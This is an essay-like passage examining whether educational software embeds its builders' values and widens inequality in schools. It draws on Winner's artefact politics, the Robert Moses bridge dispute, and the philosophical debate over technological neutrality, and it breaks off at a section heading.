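# Does Educational Technology Reproduce the Values of Its Builders in Unequal Schools?

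## The claim and its three parts

Educational technology (edtech) is the software, hardware and digital services that schools use for teaching, assessment and administration. Schools rarely make it themselves. It comes from companies, foundations, universities, state agencies and exam regulators, and "builder" here means any of these, whether it wrote the code or only paid for it. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that technical things can embody forms of power and authority. Applied to education, the argument is roughly that builders put their own aims and assumptions into their products, schools adopt these along with the products, and the students who started with the least fare worst.

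People who worry about edtech tend to make the whole argument at once. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New evidence submission* (2026) warned a parliamentary committee that technology in schools may widen existing inequalities, and that the values and biases embedded in it get too little attention. A person can accept either warning and reject the other.

### What the software does

A homework platform sets exercises and collects the answers. An adaptive platform also uses each student's earlier answers to choose their next task. Marking software scores quizzes and, increasingly, essays. Some newer products mark work with a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes and answers in ordinary language. The model can also explain mistakes to the student. An early warning system is a statistical model that estimates each student's risk of failing or not graduating.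 Most schools also run a management information system, a database of attendance, marks and contact details that teachers and heads use to produce reports.

In *Assessment of the education technology market in England* (2026), a report for the Department for Education, Bolibruchova, Hugill and colleagues counted 1,123 edtech companies in the UK with a combined turnover of about £6.5 billion a year. They sorted the market into seven types: core teaching content, personalised learning, immersive tools such as virtual reality, assistive technology for students with disabilities, administration, assessment, and hardware. Core teaching content has the largest turnover, and assessment is growing fastest, at about 18% a year. Administration tools had the steadiest use in the one large group of state schools whose usage records they analysed.

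Their figures also show a mismatch between what schools buy and what investors back. Personalised learning products earned £77 million and attracted £187 million of investment. Assistive products earned more, £96 million, but attracted £8.6 million. Bolibruchova and colleagues take this as a sign that investors expect future demand for AI. The mismatch is a reason to ask whose priorities decide which products get made, though it doesn't prove anything about what is inside them.

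Some of the software used in schools was not built for education. *Artificial advantage* (Latham and Montacute, 2025), a report for the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, found that 62% of teachers in England had used AI tools in the previous month. Many of these tools are general products like ChatGPT.

### The schools that use it

The same product can be used in very different schools. According to the Department for Education's *Schools, pupils and their characteristics* (2026), 26.5% of pupils in England's state schools were eligible for free school meals in January 2026. The rate was 33.0% in the North East and 21.1% in the South East. At that time, families on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, normally qualified if they earned less than £7,400 a year after tax, not counting benefits. The government widened eligibility from the 2026/27 school year, so later counts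 will not be directly comparable. State primary classes averaged 26.1 pupils and secondary classes 22.6. Independent schools, most of which charge fees, taught 6.3% of all pupils.

Staffing is uneven too. England is short of teachers, and Latham and Montacute note that the shortage affects disadvantaged schools more. In the United States, school districts raise a large part of their budgets locally, much of it from property taxes, so a district's wealth fairly directly affects what its schools can spend. English state schools get extra money for each disadvantaged pupil (the "pupil premium"), which weakens that link, but the other differences remain.

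### Social reproduction, and the case for schools

Social reproduction is the process by which schooling passes advantage and disadvantage from one generation to the next. Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron gave the best-known account of it in *Reproduction in Education, Society and Culture*, published in French in 1970. In their account, families pass on different amounts of what Bourdieu called cultural capital, such as ways of speaking, familiarity with books, and ease with the kind of talk teachers like. Schools reward these things without teaching them to everyone. Exams then turn the inherited advantage into certificates, which look like a record of talent and effort, so even the students who lose out tend to accept the result.

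On this account, nobody in the school needs to intend the outcome. Fair-minded teachers can apply one standard to all children, and that standard can still favour some of them. The theory appeals to critics of edtech because software applies one standard to all very consistently.

The rival view is that schools make up for some of what homes lack. The American reformer Horace Mann called education "the great equalizer" in 1848, and there is some evidence for this. Douglas Downey, Paul von Hippel and Beckett Broh, in *Are Schools the Great Equalizer?* (2004), compared how fast young American children learned in term and over the summer. Gaps between richer and poorer children grew mainly in the summer, which suggests that school had been limiting them. The gap between Black and white children was an exception and grew faster in term. Von Hippel and Caitlin Hamrock later found that whether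 schools seem to equalize depends a good deal on how the tests are scaled. Their more robust finding was that most of the gap is already there when children start school.

English figures fit either view. In the Education Policy Institute's *Disadvantage* (2026), researchers put disadvantaged children 4.9 months behind their peers at age five, 10.0 months behind at the end of primary school and 19.0 months behind at the end of secondary school. The gap grows while children are in school, but they are also growing up in unequal homes for all of those years, and it might have grown faster without school. (The three figures also come from different year groups, measured in 2025.)

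If Downey and colleagues were right that school hours are more equal than the hours outside them, a homework platform moves some learning into the less equal hours. That could widen gaps whatever the builder believed.

Politicians have taken up the vocabulary of reproducing inequality. *AI and Inequalities in Schools* (Donald, 2026) quotes the line "Public education should reduce rather than reproduce inequality" from a government-commissioned review by the former minister Alan Milburn.

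### Three claims

The claim that edtech reproduces its builders' values in unequal schools breaks into three.

- **The origin claim:** software contains the values of its builder.
- **The transfer claim:** those values survive into classroom use and change what teachers and students do.
- **The inequality claim:** the result falls harder on disadvantaged students, or widens the gap between them and others.

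An invented example shows how some parts of the claim can be true without the others. A company makes a maths homework platform. Its founders believe that nobody should move on before mastering the basics, so the program keeps students on each topic until they get three answers in a row right. Two schools buy it. Hill School has few poor students and Dock School has many. On a test out of 100, Hill's students average 60 and Dock's average 40.

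Suppose teachers at both schools leave the lock on. Dock's students gain six points and Hill's gain two, because more of Dock's students had missed the early topics. The founders built their belief into the product, and it has changed what students do, so the origin and transfer claims are both true. The inequality claim is false, because the gap between the schools has shrunk from 20 points to 16.

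Now suppose the teachers switch the lock off and use the program as a source of worksheets. The founders' belief is still in the code, but it affects no one, so the transfer claim fails.

Finally, the inequality claim can be true even when the builder's values play no part. The platform could be replaced with a plain bank of questions that has no lock, fixed order or recommendations and, for the sake of argument, carries no values. Each hour spent on it raises any student's score by a tenth of a point. Hill has a laptop for everyone and a member of staff who knows the program, and its students do thirty hours a year. Dock's students do ten. Hill gains three points and Dock gains one, so the gap grows to 22.

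The transfer claim isn't fully independent, since a value has to be in the software before it can reach the classroom. Software can still change a classroom without any such value. If typing fractions is awkward, teachers may set fewer fraction problems, though nobody at the company wanted that. Designers use the term "affordance" for an action that an object makes easy or hard for a given user.

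Real rules like "three in a row" may also do the opposite of what happened at Dock School. Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, point out that such a rule rests on an assumption about how students learn that may not hold everywhere. They also describe simulations of a related problem, in which a program fits one model of learning to fast and slow learners together, making the slower learners more likely to get too little practice.

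The inequality claim joins two outcomes with an "or", and one can occur without the other. An early warning system that mistakenly flags poor students more often wrongs them whether or not test scores change. A program that helps everyone, but helps better-off students more, widens the gap without lowering anyone's score. Whether this second outcome is bad is open to dispute. Holstein and Doroudi record the objection that schools should not hold back quick students to narrow the gap, and that narrowing gaps is only one aim of education. They reply that designers may have to trade one aim against the other, and should do so deliberately rather than by default. That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight narrowing the gap should get, and people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about that.

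### Access, use and benefit

Software can reach the inequality claim by more than one route. Unequal access means that some students can't get at the software, or can't get at it properly. Unequal use means that students have it but spend different amounts of time on it, or do different things with it. Unequal benefit means that the same use teaches some students more than others. As a rough piece of arithmetic:

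average gain = share of students with access × hours of use × gain per hour

The numbers below are invented.

| | Better-off students | Disadvantaged students |
|---|---|---|
| Share with access | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Hours of use a year | 30 | 20 |
| Gain per hour (points) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average gain (points) | 2.85 | 1.28 |

The software widens the gap by 1.57 points. If a government then buys devices until disadvantaged students have the same 0.95 access, their gain rises to 1.52 and the gap still widens by 1.33. Most of the problem is in the other two rows. (In practice the rows affect one another: a student who learns little from an hour may not come back for the next one.)

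Access is the easiest part to count. Holstein and Doroudi cite a 2015 survey in which 5% of American families with children had no computer and 15% had no internet subscription. Those figures are old. Having only a phone may not be enough. In 2016 research they also cite, 35% of children whose only connection was mobile often went online to follow their own interests, compared with 52% of those with a desktop or laptop, though the two groups of families surely differ in other ways. Language can also shut students out. A program that gives hints only in English is harder for students still learning the language, and 21.6% of pupils in England have a first language other than English, though many of them speak English fluently.

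On use, Holstein and Doroudi draw on a review by Justin Reich and Mizuko Ito, which found that schools and students tend to use new technology unequally even when they have equal access to it. Better-resourced schools tend to use it in more innovative ways. Staff training is one likely reason. Latham and Montacute found that 45% of private school teachers in England had received formal training in AI, compared with 21% in state schools. Among state schools, the figure was 26% in those with the most affluent intakes and 18% in those with the least.

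This tendency has exceptions. Latham and Montacute describe Thistle Hill Academy, a primary school in a deprived part of Kent where 54% of pupils qualify for the pupil premium. It gives every pupil a device from the age of seven. Each term, a member of staff introduces one new AI tool that school leaders have already trained on. The head says the aim is to reduce barriers to learning. The products include ordinary Microsoft ones, so the purpose came from the school. There are no results to show whether it worked.

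Benefit is the hardest part to measure because it requires trials that report results separately for poorer students. In *Understanding Quality Characteristics of EdTech*, Haßler, Huntington and colleagues (2025) reviewed such evidence for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research on teaching. They found that edtech had a positive effect on average, but a smaller one for disadvantaged pupils. Kempner, in *Harnessing the potential of EdTech*, reports that the review covered 189 studies and cautions that far fewer of them looked at disadvantaged pupils, which makes that result less certain. The smaller effect may partly reflect which studies reported on those pupils. Still, in *How EdTech interventions can support learning*, the charity now advises developers to prioritise preventing a wider gap between disadvantaged pupils and their peers.

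### What would count against each claim

The origin claim is easy to make and hard to refute, because a critic can read a value into nearly any feature afterwards. A fairer test is to predict from the builder's own documents what the product should look like if the claim is true, before examining the product. The claim would be weaker if builders with opposed aims kept producing the same software, or if the features in question came from technical limits or schools' requests.

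The strongest evidence against the transfer claim would be schools using the same software in different ways, each following its own habits. Teachers have room to vary their practice. In IFF Research's *Technology in schools survey 2024 to 2025*, 56% of teachers in England said that a school policy guided their choice of classroom technology but that they could also make their own decisions. The claim would look strong if schools with quite different habits all began to teach the way the software assumes.

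Trials in which disadvantaged students gain as much as others, or more, count against the inequality claim, provided that poorer schools also get the product and use it as much. A lack of evidence about disadvantaged students does not count against it. Donald, who chairs the Department for Education's Science Advisory Council, argues that judging evidence without asking whether a tool works differently for disadvantaged pupils could itself increase inequality. Most schools could not fill this gap with their own records, since only 35% of the leaders in the IFF Research survey had any plan or mechanism for monitoring whether their technology was effective. Test scores also miss other effects on children. Sonia Livingstone, quoted in LSE's *Researchers find major gaps in evidence on educational technology in schools*, says much of the research has looked at attainment and far too little is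 known about children's wellbeing, development and rights.

National figures are a poor substitute for trials. Kenney (2026), in *9 things we learned from 2026 key stage 4 data*, reported that the gap between disadvantaged pupils and their peers at GCSE, the exams that English students take at sixteen, had shrunk by the largest amount since before the pandemic, but that experts could not tell whether the improvement was genuine. The usual measure of poverty is eligibility for free school meals, and while Universal Credit replaced older benefits, the government let pupils keep their free meals even if their families' incomes rose. The disadvantaged group therefore came to include more families who were no longer so poor, and its average score could rise without any student learning more. The Education Policy Institute built a new measure to avoid this problem, and on that measure the gap at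 the end of secondary school in 2025 was the joint widest since 2013. A product that spread through schools in the same years could appear to succeed on one measure and fail on the other without having had any effect.

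## Winner's argument that artefacts have politics

The origin claim owes much to Winner's (1980) *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay about bridges, factories and farm machinery. Winner asked whether people can judge machines by the forms of power and authority they embody, as well as by their efficiency and side effects. Opponents of nuclear power were already arguing that reactors would push societies towards authoritarian government, and enthusiasts had praised the factory system, the car and television as democratising forces. Winner asked what such claims could mean, given that "people have politics, not things."

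### Two views that Winner rejects

Winner distinguishes his position from two others. The first is technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own and then shapes society to fit. Winner calls it naive and spends little time on it. The second is that technology doesn't matter in itself, only the social or economic system around it. He has more sympathy for this view because it makes people ask who was behind a machine. Taken literally, though, it implies that once a researcher has found the powerful people behind a machine, there is nothing more to learn from the machine itself.

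For schools, the first view predicts that the same software will produce the same kind of classroom everywhere. The second predicts that funding, staffing and family income will explain whatever happens after a school buys the software. Winner means his own position to complement social explanations, so he could be right even if software matters much less than poverty.

By "politics" Winner means "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within them. A classroom is such an association, in which somebody decides what each student works on next, who can see the marks, and whether a student can challenge one. On this definition, a bridge has politics if it helps to fix who can go where, whether or not it expresses anyone's opinions. This is narrower than "values" in the origin claim. A designer's belief that children learn fractions best from pictures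 is a value, but it has no politics unless it moves a decision from one person to another.

### Designs that settle an issue

In the first of Winner's two kinds of case, the design or arrangement of a device settles an issue in a community. His best-known example is the parkways of Long Island, outside New York City. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s onwards, built some two hundred low overpasses over them. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Drawing on *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. This limited their access to Jones Beach, Moses's seaside park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

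The second example is Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s he installed pneumatic moulding machines there, at a cost of about $500,000. He was fighting the moulders' union at the time, and unskilled workers could run the new machines. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost. The company abandoned them after three years, but by then the union was gone.

McCormick fits the origin claim less well than Moses does. Nothing in Winner's account suggests that the makers of the machines cared about the union, and another owner could have installed the same equipment with the union's agreement. The purpose came from McCormick, as the buyer. A head teacher who buys a monitoring product to discipline a difficult department is in the same position, and it would be unfair to attribute that purpose to the company that wrote the software.

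Winner admits that these two stories sound "almost conspiratorial", and he goes on to cases where nobody meant any harm. For most of the twentieth century, the design of buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing kept many disabled people out of public life, which he attributes to long neglect. Architects who drew a flight of steps were not thinking about wheelchair users, but still shut them out. After disabled Americans organised and made the point publicly in the 1970s, designers began to rebuild.

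The tomato harvester is Winner's most detailed case. Researchers at the University of California worked on it from the late 1940s. In one pass, it cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and, in later models, sorts the tomatoes electronically. Breeders developed a tougher, less tasty tomato to survive the handling. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000. Spread over 1,000 tons, that price is $50 a ton, and over 20,000 tons it is $2.50, so the machine made sense only for large growers. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, while tonnage rose. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost.

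Winner blames a long-standing pattern in which publicly funded agricultural colleges tended to favour big growers, so that "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". He does not blame the inventors, and William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, cleared them of any wish to concentrate the industry. The figures don't isolate the machine's effect, however. In 1964 the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican farmworkers to California, so growers lost a supply of cheap labour in the same years. Some small growers might have given up anyway.

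This case is more useful than Moses for thinking about schools, because few people suppose that edtech companies want poor students to fail. It also makes the origin claim harder to test, because the university's stated aims would not have revealed the bias. Someone would have had to list the problems its researchers chose to work on and ask whose problems they were.

### Requiring a regime, or only suiting it

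In all of those cases, someone could have built or arranged the thing differently. Winner's second kind of case is the "inherently political" technology, which leaves no such room, so choosing it means choosing a form of political life. He takes an early version of the idea from Friedrich Engels, who wrote against the anarchists in 1872. Engels argued that even if a revolution removed the capitalists and the workers owned the cotton mill, the cotton would still have to pass through several operations in different rooms, and the steam engine would still set the timing. The spinners would have to keep regular hours and obey whoever coordinated the work, or production would stop. Engels thought the same of railways and ships at sea. His collaborator Karl Marx expected the opposite in *Capital*, that modern machinery would eventually do away with the factory hierarchy.

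Winner distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the stronger one, a technology *requires* certain social conditions, and in practice will not work unless people maintain them. In the weaker one, it is *strongly compatible* with those conditions but could work under others. Supporters of solar power made the weaker claim. They argued that scattered panels suit communities that want to run their own affairs, but not that solar power requires democracy. Winner also asks whether the conditions apply within the operation of the technology, as in Engels's argument about the mill, or in the wider society.

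The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular political arrangement. Any state that has one, democratic or not, needs a rigid chain of command to control it, and a democracy then has to stop those habits from spreading into the rest of its government. Railways are a less clear case. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that nineteenth-century railways could not run safely and regularly without layers of salaried managers, and that small family firms mostly couldn't run them. Winner accepts that big technical systems go well with central control. He leaves open whether they require it, since people had pointed to worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Swedish car factories as counterexamples. He thinks evidence alone can't decide the question, because the answer depends partly on what people are willing to count as necessary.

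Winner adds in his conclusion that the kind of authority a technology requires can depend on context. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker.

### Is the bridge story true?

The bridges made the essay famous, but the story about them rests on weaker evidence than Winner made it sound. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced it to two interviews in Caro's book. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a planner, noticed a low bridge decades later, measured the next one with a yardstick and inferred the reason himself. Only Shapiro had first-hand knowledge of Moses's intention, and Joerges knew of no earlier source for the story.

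Joerges also objected that ordinary roads already crossed Long Island, so Black New Yorkers could get to its beaches without the parkways. He added that American parkways barred buses and lorries almost everywhere, so Moses was doing what other park commissioners did. Engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost a great deal, for vehicles that the rules kept out anyway.

In the same issue of the journal, the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. In a post to a mailing list for historians of computing, Berry (2015) quoted them as saying they had considered publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". Their article was more guarded. According to Joerges's reply, *Scams cannot be busted* (1999), they called the story a form of urban legend that no amount of checking would end, and warned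 against assuming that anyone had established what Moses intended.

The timetable doesn't refute what Caro wrote. History News Network's *Sometimes it Comes in Handy to Understand Historical Examples of Systemic Racism* reprints the passage, in which Caro says that buses had to take local roads, making the trips "discouragingly long and arduous". He was describing a worse journey, and the idea that the parkway was the only way to the sea came mostly from later retellings.

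In 2017, Thomas Campanella, who teaches planning at Cornell, compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021). The eastbound clearances average 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, according to the figures in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. History News Network notes that four of the Southern State bridges are under eight feet, compared with one across the three Westchester County parkways that served as the model.

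Campanella agreed with Joerges that parkways excluded buses for reasons unrelated to race, but this did not explain why the bridges were unusually low. Jacobson (2021), in *Pete Buttigieg is right*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports Campanella's view that looks may have played a part but that the low bridges lend weight to the charge of racism. The measurements are consistent with Shapiro's story, but they would also be consistent with a fondness for low rustic arches, so they support his testimony but cannot establish the motive on their own.

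Whether or not the bridges kept anyone away, the park authorities had other means of doing so. Buses could enter state parks by local roads, but they needed a permit. Town of Babylon's *Robert Moses Left A Tremendous Legacy* (2020) describes two 1932 reports in the *New York Amsterdam News*, a Black newspaper. One reported that the park commission had banned party buses from Jones Beach at weekends and on holidays. The other reported that it had refused a permit to the Mills Citizens' Voters League and directed the group to Rockaway Beach.

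Shapiro also told Caro that officials sent Poverty Program youth trips to beaches on Long Island's north shore. "We don't offer [Jones Beach]," he said, according to Caro's interview notes, which Katzive (2024) saw on display and describes in *New-York Historical Society Celebrates The Power Broker at 50*. Joerges also quotes a 1951 report in which Moses himself called the 80-cent one-way fare to Jones Beach a major deterrent to low-income families.

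Caro did look for evidence of the result. Associated Press (2021) reported that in the early 1970s he and his wife Ina stood near the entrance to Jones Beach, tracked the people coming in and found that the overwhelming majority were white. Their tally can't separate the effect of the bridges from that of the permits, the fare, the lack of a railway, or people's understandable reluctance to visit a park whose staff didn't want them there.

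The case that Moses built his prejudice into the bridges is fairly good, though it relies heavily on one man's memory. The case that the bridges changed who went to the beach is weak, because a ban already kept buses off the parkways. Caro was probably right about Moses, but Winner probably overstated the bridges' effect. The bridges did make the exclusion harder to undo, since a later commissioner could easily have lifted the ban, but tall buses still could not have used the parkways.

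### What survives without the bridges

Most of Winner's essay, including the examples of the steps, the harvester and the bomb, doesn't depend on anything Moses did. The historian James Sumner pointed out in the same mailing-list discussion that only three of its paragraphs concern the bridges. He thought the argument about nuclear power was stronger. Winner worried that if plutonium became a common fuel, governments would have to guard against theft with background checks, wiretaps and informers.

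Joerges's main objection doesn't depend on Moses either. In his reply he said that disproving the story had never been the point. He doubts Winner's claims about any technical artefact, because he thinks power lies in who has the right to control a thing's use, and only rarely and trivially in its shape. The permits at Jones Beach fit this view very well, but a flight of steps does not. A wheelchair user may have every right to enter the town hall and still be unable to get in until someone builds a ramp. Joerges might call that trivial, but it is hard to see why it should count for less than a permit.

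A modest version of Winner's thesis therefore holds. An artefact's design sometimes constrains people whatever the rules are, but more often it works alongside rules that have the same effect. Before crediting or blaming a design for an effect, an investigator has to check whether a rule was already producing it. If a school already teaches maths in ability groups, a program that sorts students by ability may change very little. None of this settles whether a value is "in" the object in the philosopher's sense.

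### School software in the same terms

Some school software settles an issue before the lesson starts. The three-in-a-row lock in the invented maths platform determines when a student may move on, and if the teacher can't turn it off, the company has taken over a decision that used to be the teacher's. A quiz that works only with a mouse excludes students who can't use one, just as the flight of steps excludes people who can't climb it, and usually through the same lack of thought.

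Other products only apply a rule made elsewhere, though they seem to settle the issue themselves. In England, the Department for Education sets the codes that schools use to record absence. A database that offers only those codes limits what a teacher can record about a child who stays at home to look after a parent, but a paper register would have the same limit.

A larger group of products merely suits certain schools, and these are Winner's "strongly compatible" cases. An adaptive platform works well for students working alone at their own speed and badly for a teacher who wants thirty children to argue about one problem, though she can still put one of its questions on the board for them to argue about. A dashboard that ranks classes by average score suits managers who compare teachers, though a group of teachers could use it among themselves to decide what to reteach.

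The harvester example suggests that a product may also suit large schools better than small ones, though this is less obvious. If a product takes twenty hours to set up whatever the size of the school, that is less than a minute per student in a school of 1,500 and six minutes in a school of 200. A product that needs a trained data manager will suit schools that can hire one. Nobody has to want this outcome, and the builder might well be proud of the features that cause it.

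The school software that comes closest to requiring a particular form of authority is a national exam taken on screen. The results are comparable only if students face equivalent questions under the same conditions and nobody sees the questions early, so a central body has to control the content, the timing and the identity checks. But paper exams need the same control, so the requirement comes from wanting comparable results. When a student uses the same software at home for practice, it needs no such authority, just as Winner's ship needs a captain at sea but only a caretaker at the dock.

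An adaptive platform also has one strict requirement: it needs some record of earlier answers to choose the next task. That requirement doesn't settle whether the student, the school or the company keeps the record, or who may read it. By this standard, no ordinary school product resembles the atom bomb, and most are much more flexible than a railway. Winner's remarks on practical necessity still apply, since he noticed that talk of what a system needs tends to displace moral argument. When a supplier says that its product needs live data on every child, it is worth asking what the data are for.

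The two versions also need different evidence. One school that runs a product without trouble under the opposite arrangement refutes the claim that the product "requires" a particular arrangement, but it is very weak evidence against the claim that the two are "strongly compatible". That claim is about what usually happens, so it can only be tested in many schools.

### Who chooses, and when

Winner distinguishes two choices that a society makes about a technology. The first is whether to develop and adopt it at all, and the second is which features it should have, which can matter just as much. After a power company wins permission for a line, people can still fight over the route and the design of the towers. Adding electronic sorters to the basic harvester changed its effect on wealth and power in California farming. The historian David Noble compared two ways of automating machine tools.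 One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, and the other ran from numerical instructions, usually prepared away from the shop floor. The two methods used similar components, but the choice between them affected how much power workers kept.

Schools mostly get the first choice, whether to adopt a product. The builder has made nearly all of the second, which features it has, before a salesperson arrives, and the school can adjust only the settings the builder left open. Whether the lock has an off switch is therefore political by Winner's definition, even if the company considers it a minor setting. With general-purpose chatbots, a school may not get even the first choice, because teachers can start using them on their own.

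Winner also argues that people have by far the most latitude the very first time they introduce a technology, because equipment, money and habit then fix the early choices. He compares this first introduction to founding a state or passing a basic law. A school can always cancel a licence, but after five years it may also have to abandon lesson plans built around the product, retrain its staff and move student records out of a format that no other program reads well. A school that is short of teachers will find this harder.

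Software differs from concrete because the company can change a feature overnight for every school that uses it. The flexibility that Winner expected to vanish may therefore vanish only for the customer and stay with the company. His example of disabled access also shows that people can revise old commitments, though it took a political movement and a great deal of rebuilding.

If the latitude is greatest at the start, it matters which schools buy first. Builders presumably listen to their first customers. If those are mostly well-staffed schools with a device for every student, their requests will shape the product, and poorer schools that buy it later will get a design that others have settled. This is conjecture, but a company's early customer list and feature requests would be enough to check it.

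## Whether software has values apart from the people who use it

Winner could call a flight of steps political without deciding whether the steps contain a value, because by politics he meant arrangements of power. The origin claim depends on the answer, since it places the builder's values inside the software. Philosophers use the term neutrality thesis for the opposing view that people and their uses have values but tools do not. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes a remark that Noam Chomsky reportedly made, comparing technology to a hammer, which is equally good for building a house and for crushing a skull. Costa and Andrade (2024) describe the neutrality thesis as a common position, and say that whether it is true is one of the most enduring questions in the philosophy of technology.

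### One list, two teachers

Suppose the invented maths platform has a screen that ranks a teacher's students, with those who did the least homework that week at the top. Two teachers at Dock School, the one with many poor students, open it. The same software produces both lists, but Ms Reed invites the first five students on hers to a lunchtime session, while Mr Shaw gives the first five on his a detention. Several of Mr Shaw's five have no computer at home, so he is punishing them for something they couldn't easily help.

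### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, gave the thesis its fullest defence in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's 2014 collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. On this view a screen can't have values because, unlike a teacher, it can't endorse anything.

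Pitt then asks where in the object anyone could find the value. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller quotes him on Winner's bridges. Pitt imagines somebody looking at the plans of an overpass and pointing to the arrow that gives its height. That height is one number among many in the plans, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks any of them as racism. He would find the same thing in the platform's code, where a line sorts students by minutes of homework, from lowest to highest. Changing one word would reverse the order, but neither version of the line would contain any kindness or harshness.

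The opposite uses people make of the same thing also suggest that the values belong to its users. When some people said that the football stadium at Pitt's university embodied values, Pitt asked whose values they were. The president saw prestige in it, the players saw a step towards a professional career, and the students saw everything good about the place. Similarly, if the list embodied Ms Reed's concern for her students, it would also have to embody Mr Shaw's severity.

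Pitt also answers the objection that technology must contain values because people with values make it. Miller illustrates Pitt's answer with engineers choosing a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling. They must decide how certain they need to be that it is safe, which depends on how much they care about safety. But every decision depends on values in this way. If the critics mean nothing more, Pitt thinks their claim is true but trivial.

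For Pitt, Ms Reed did something kind and Mr Shaw did something unfair, and the list deserves neither credit nor blame. The company's staff may still be at fault, since they may have chosen that order carelessly. Pitt worries that talk of values in machines lets people escape responsibility by blaming the machine. Miller replies that arms companies use the neutrality thesis to do the same, by saying that they only supply neutral tools.

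### Whether anyone can find the value

Miller thinks Pitt's definition of a value settles the argument in advance, because it requires endorsement and no material object could endorse anything. He prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He also argues that a value need not be easy to see. Most passers-by never notice that the bars dividing a city bench into single seats keep homeless people from lying down, but someone who asks why the bars are there can work it out. Designers sometimes write their values down. The team behind one computer game for teaching girls to program named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values in its design documents.

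Heyndels agrees that Pitt is wrong but finds Miller's criticisms unconvincing and offers a different reply. Pitt looks for the value in a purely physical description of the bridge, but such a description also leaves out the bridge's purpose. The bridge's measurements don't include "for carrying one road over another", yet Pitt readily recognises an overpass. A proper description of something people have made must include what they made it to do, which investigators can find out by ordinary empirical methods. If investigators can identify functions, Heyndels argues, they can identify values.

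This seems the better answer to Pitt's challenge about the plans, but it proves less than it may appear to. Heyndels points out that Pitt makes the strong claim that technical things *cannot* embody values, so a single good counterexample defeats it. Opponents can therefore accept that many tools are neutral, and a school that rejects Pitt's claim still doesn't know whether the homework list embodies any values.

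Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that technical decisions last. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal, and the programmers of such old systems have usually moved on. A sorting order that somebody picked in an afternoon could likewise stay in use after everyone involved in the decision has left. Pitt could reply that only the decision's effect has lasted, which doesn't prove that the code ever contained a value.

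### Designing for a value

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, in the same collection as Pitt, define what it means for an object to embody a value. They set usefulness aside, because everyone accepts that a knife is good for cutting. The dispute is about final values, meaning things worth having for their own sake, such as safety. An object can have such value because of its connections to other things, as a mother's wedding ring does. But ownership and rarity have nothing to do with an object's design, so van de Poel and Kroes count only the features its designers gave it.

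They also offer a rough test. If a thing has value, people have some reason to respond well to it, and that reason must come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised to give a friend a vase tomorrow has a reason to look after it today, but that reason comes from the promise.

On their definition, an artefact embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and its designed features can, as a result, help to achieve it in suitable circumstances. This is the intention account. Sea dikes embody safety because engineers design them to protect people from floods, and they do. A bread knife may help to keep someone healthy, but it doesn't embody health because its makers don't design it for that. A pacemaker so bad that it tends to kill patients doesn't embody the saving of life, even if its designers meant it to save lives.

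Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish between the *intended* value that designers aim for, the *embodied* value that their product can deliver, and the *realised* value that results in practice. A speed bump embodies traffic safety. On a racing track, where drivers take it as fast as they can, it still embodies safety but doesn't realise it. They suggest identifying the embodied value by looking at proper use, meaning the use that designers plan for. They admit that proper use can lead to different results in different places.

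By this definition, an investigator would need to know what the company was trying to do, because watching the two teachers won't reveal what the list embodies. Suppose the specification says that teachers should reach struggling students early, the user guide tells them to offer help, and teachers who follow the guide do help. The list then embodies support for struggling students. Ms Reed realises that value, and Mr Shaw is like the racing driver. Suppose instead that the company built the list for head teachers who wanted stricter discipline. Then it embodies discipline, and Ms Reed has found a better use for it. Or a programmer may have had to put the names in some order and picked this one without anyone discussing it. In that case the list embodies neither support nor discipline, even if every teacher who opens it hands out detentions.

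Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that people could then rarely tell which values a product embodies, because they can't see a designer's intentions and many different intentions could lie behind one design choice. A designer may use wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Surviving documents help, but members of a team can disagree. Copies are even harder to judge, because if a rival company reproduced the list exactly and sold it to strict schools, two identical screens would embody different values.

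Klenk also objects that the value could never change, except by disappearing when the product stops working, because nobody can alter what the designers intended. Yet people do find new purposes for old products, such as using portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons.

The difficulty about evidence is real, but it may not be a fault in the definition. Researchers still argue about why Moses built his bridges low, but that doesn't show he had no reason. Software companies often keep written specifications, though schools rarely get to read them. The objection about change is harder to answer, and the 2014 chapter contains no ready reply to it.

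### Rules, users and programs that adapt

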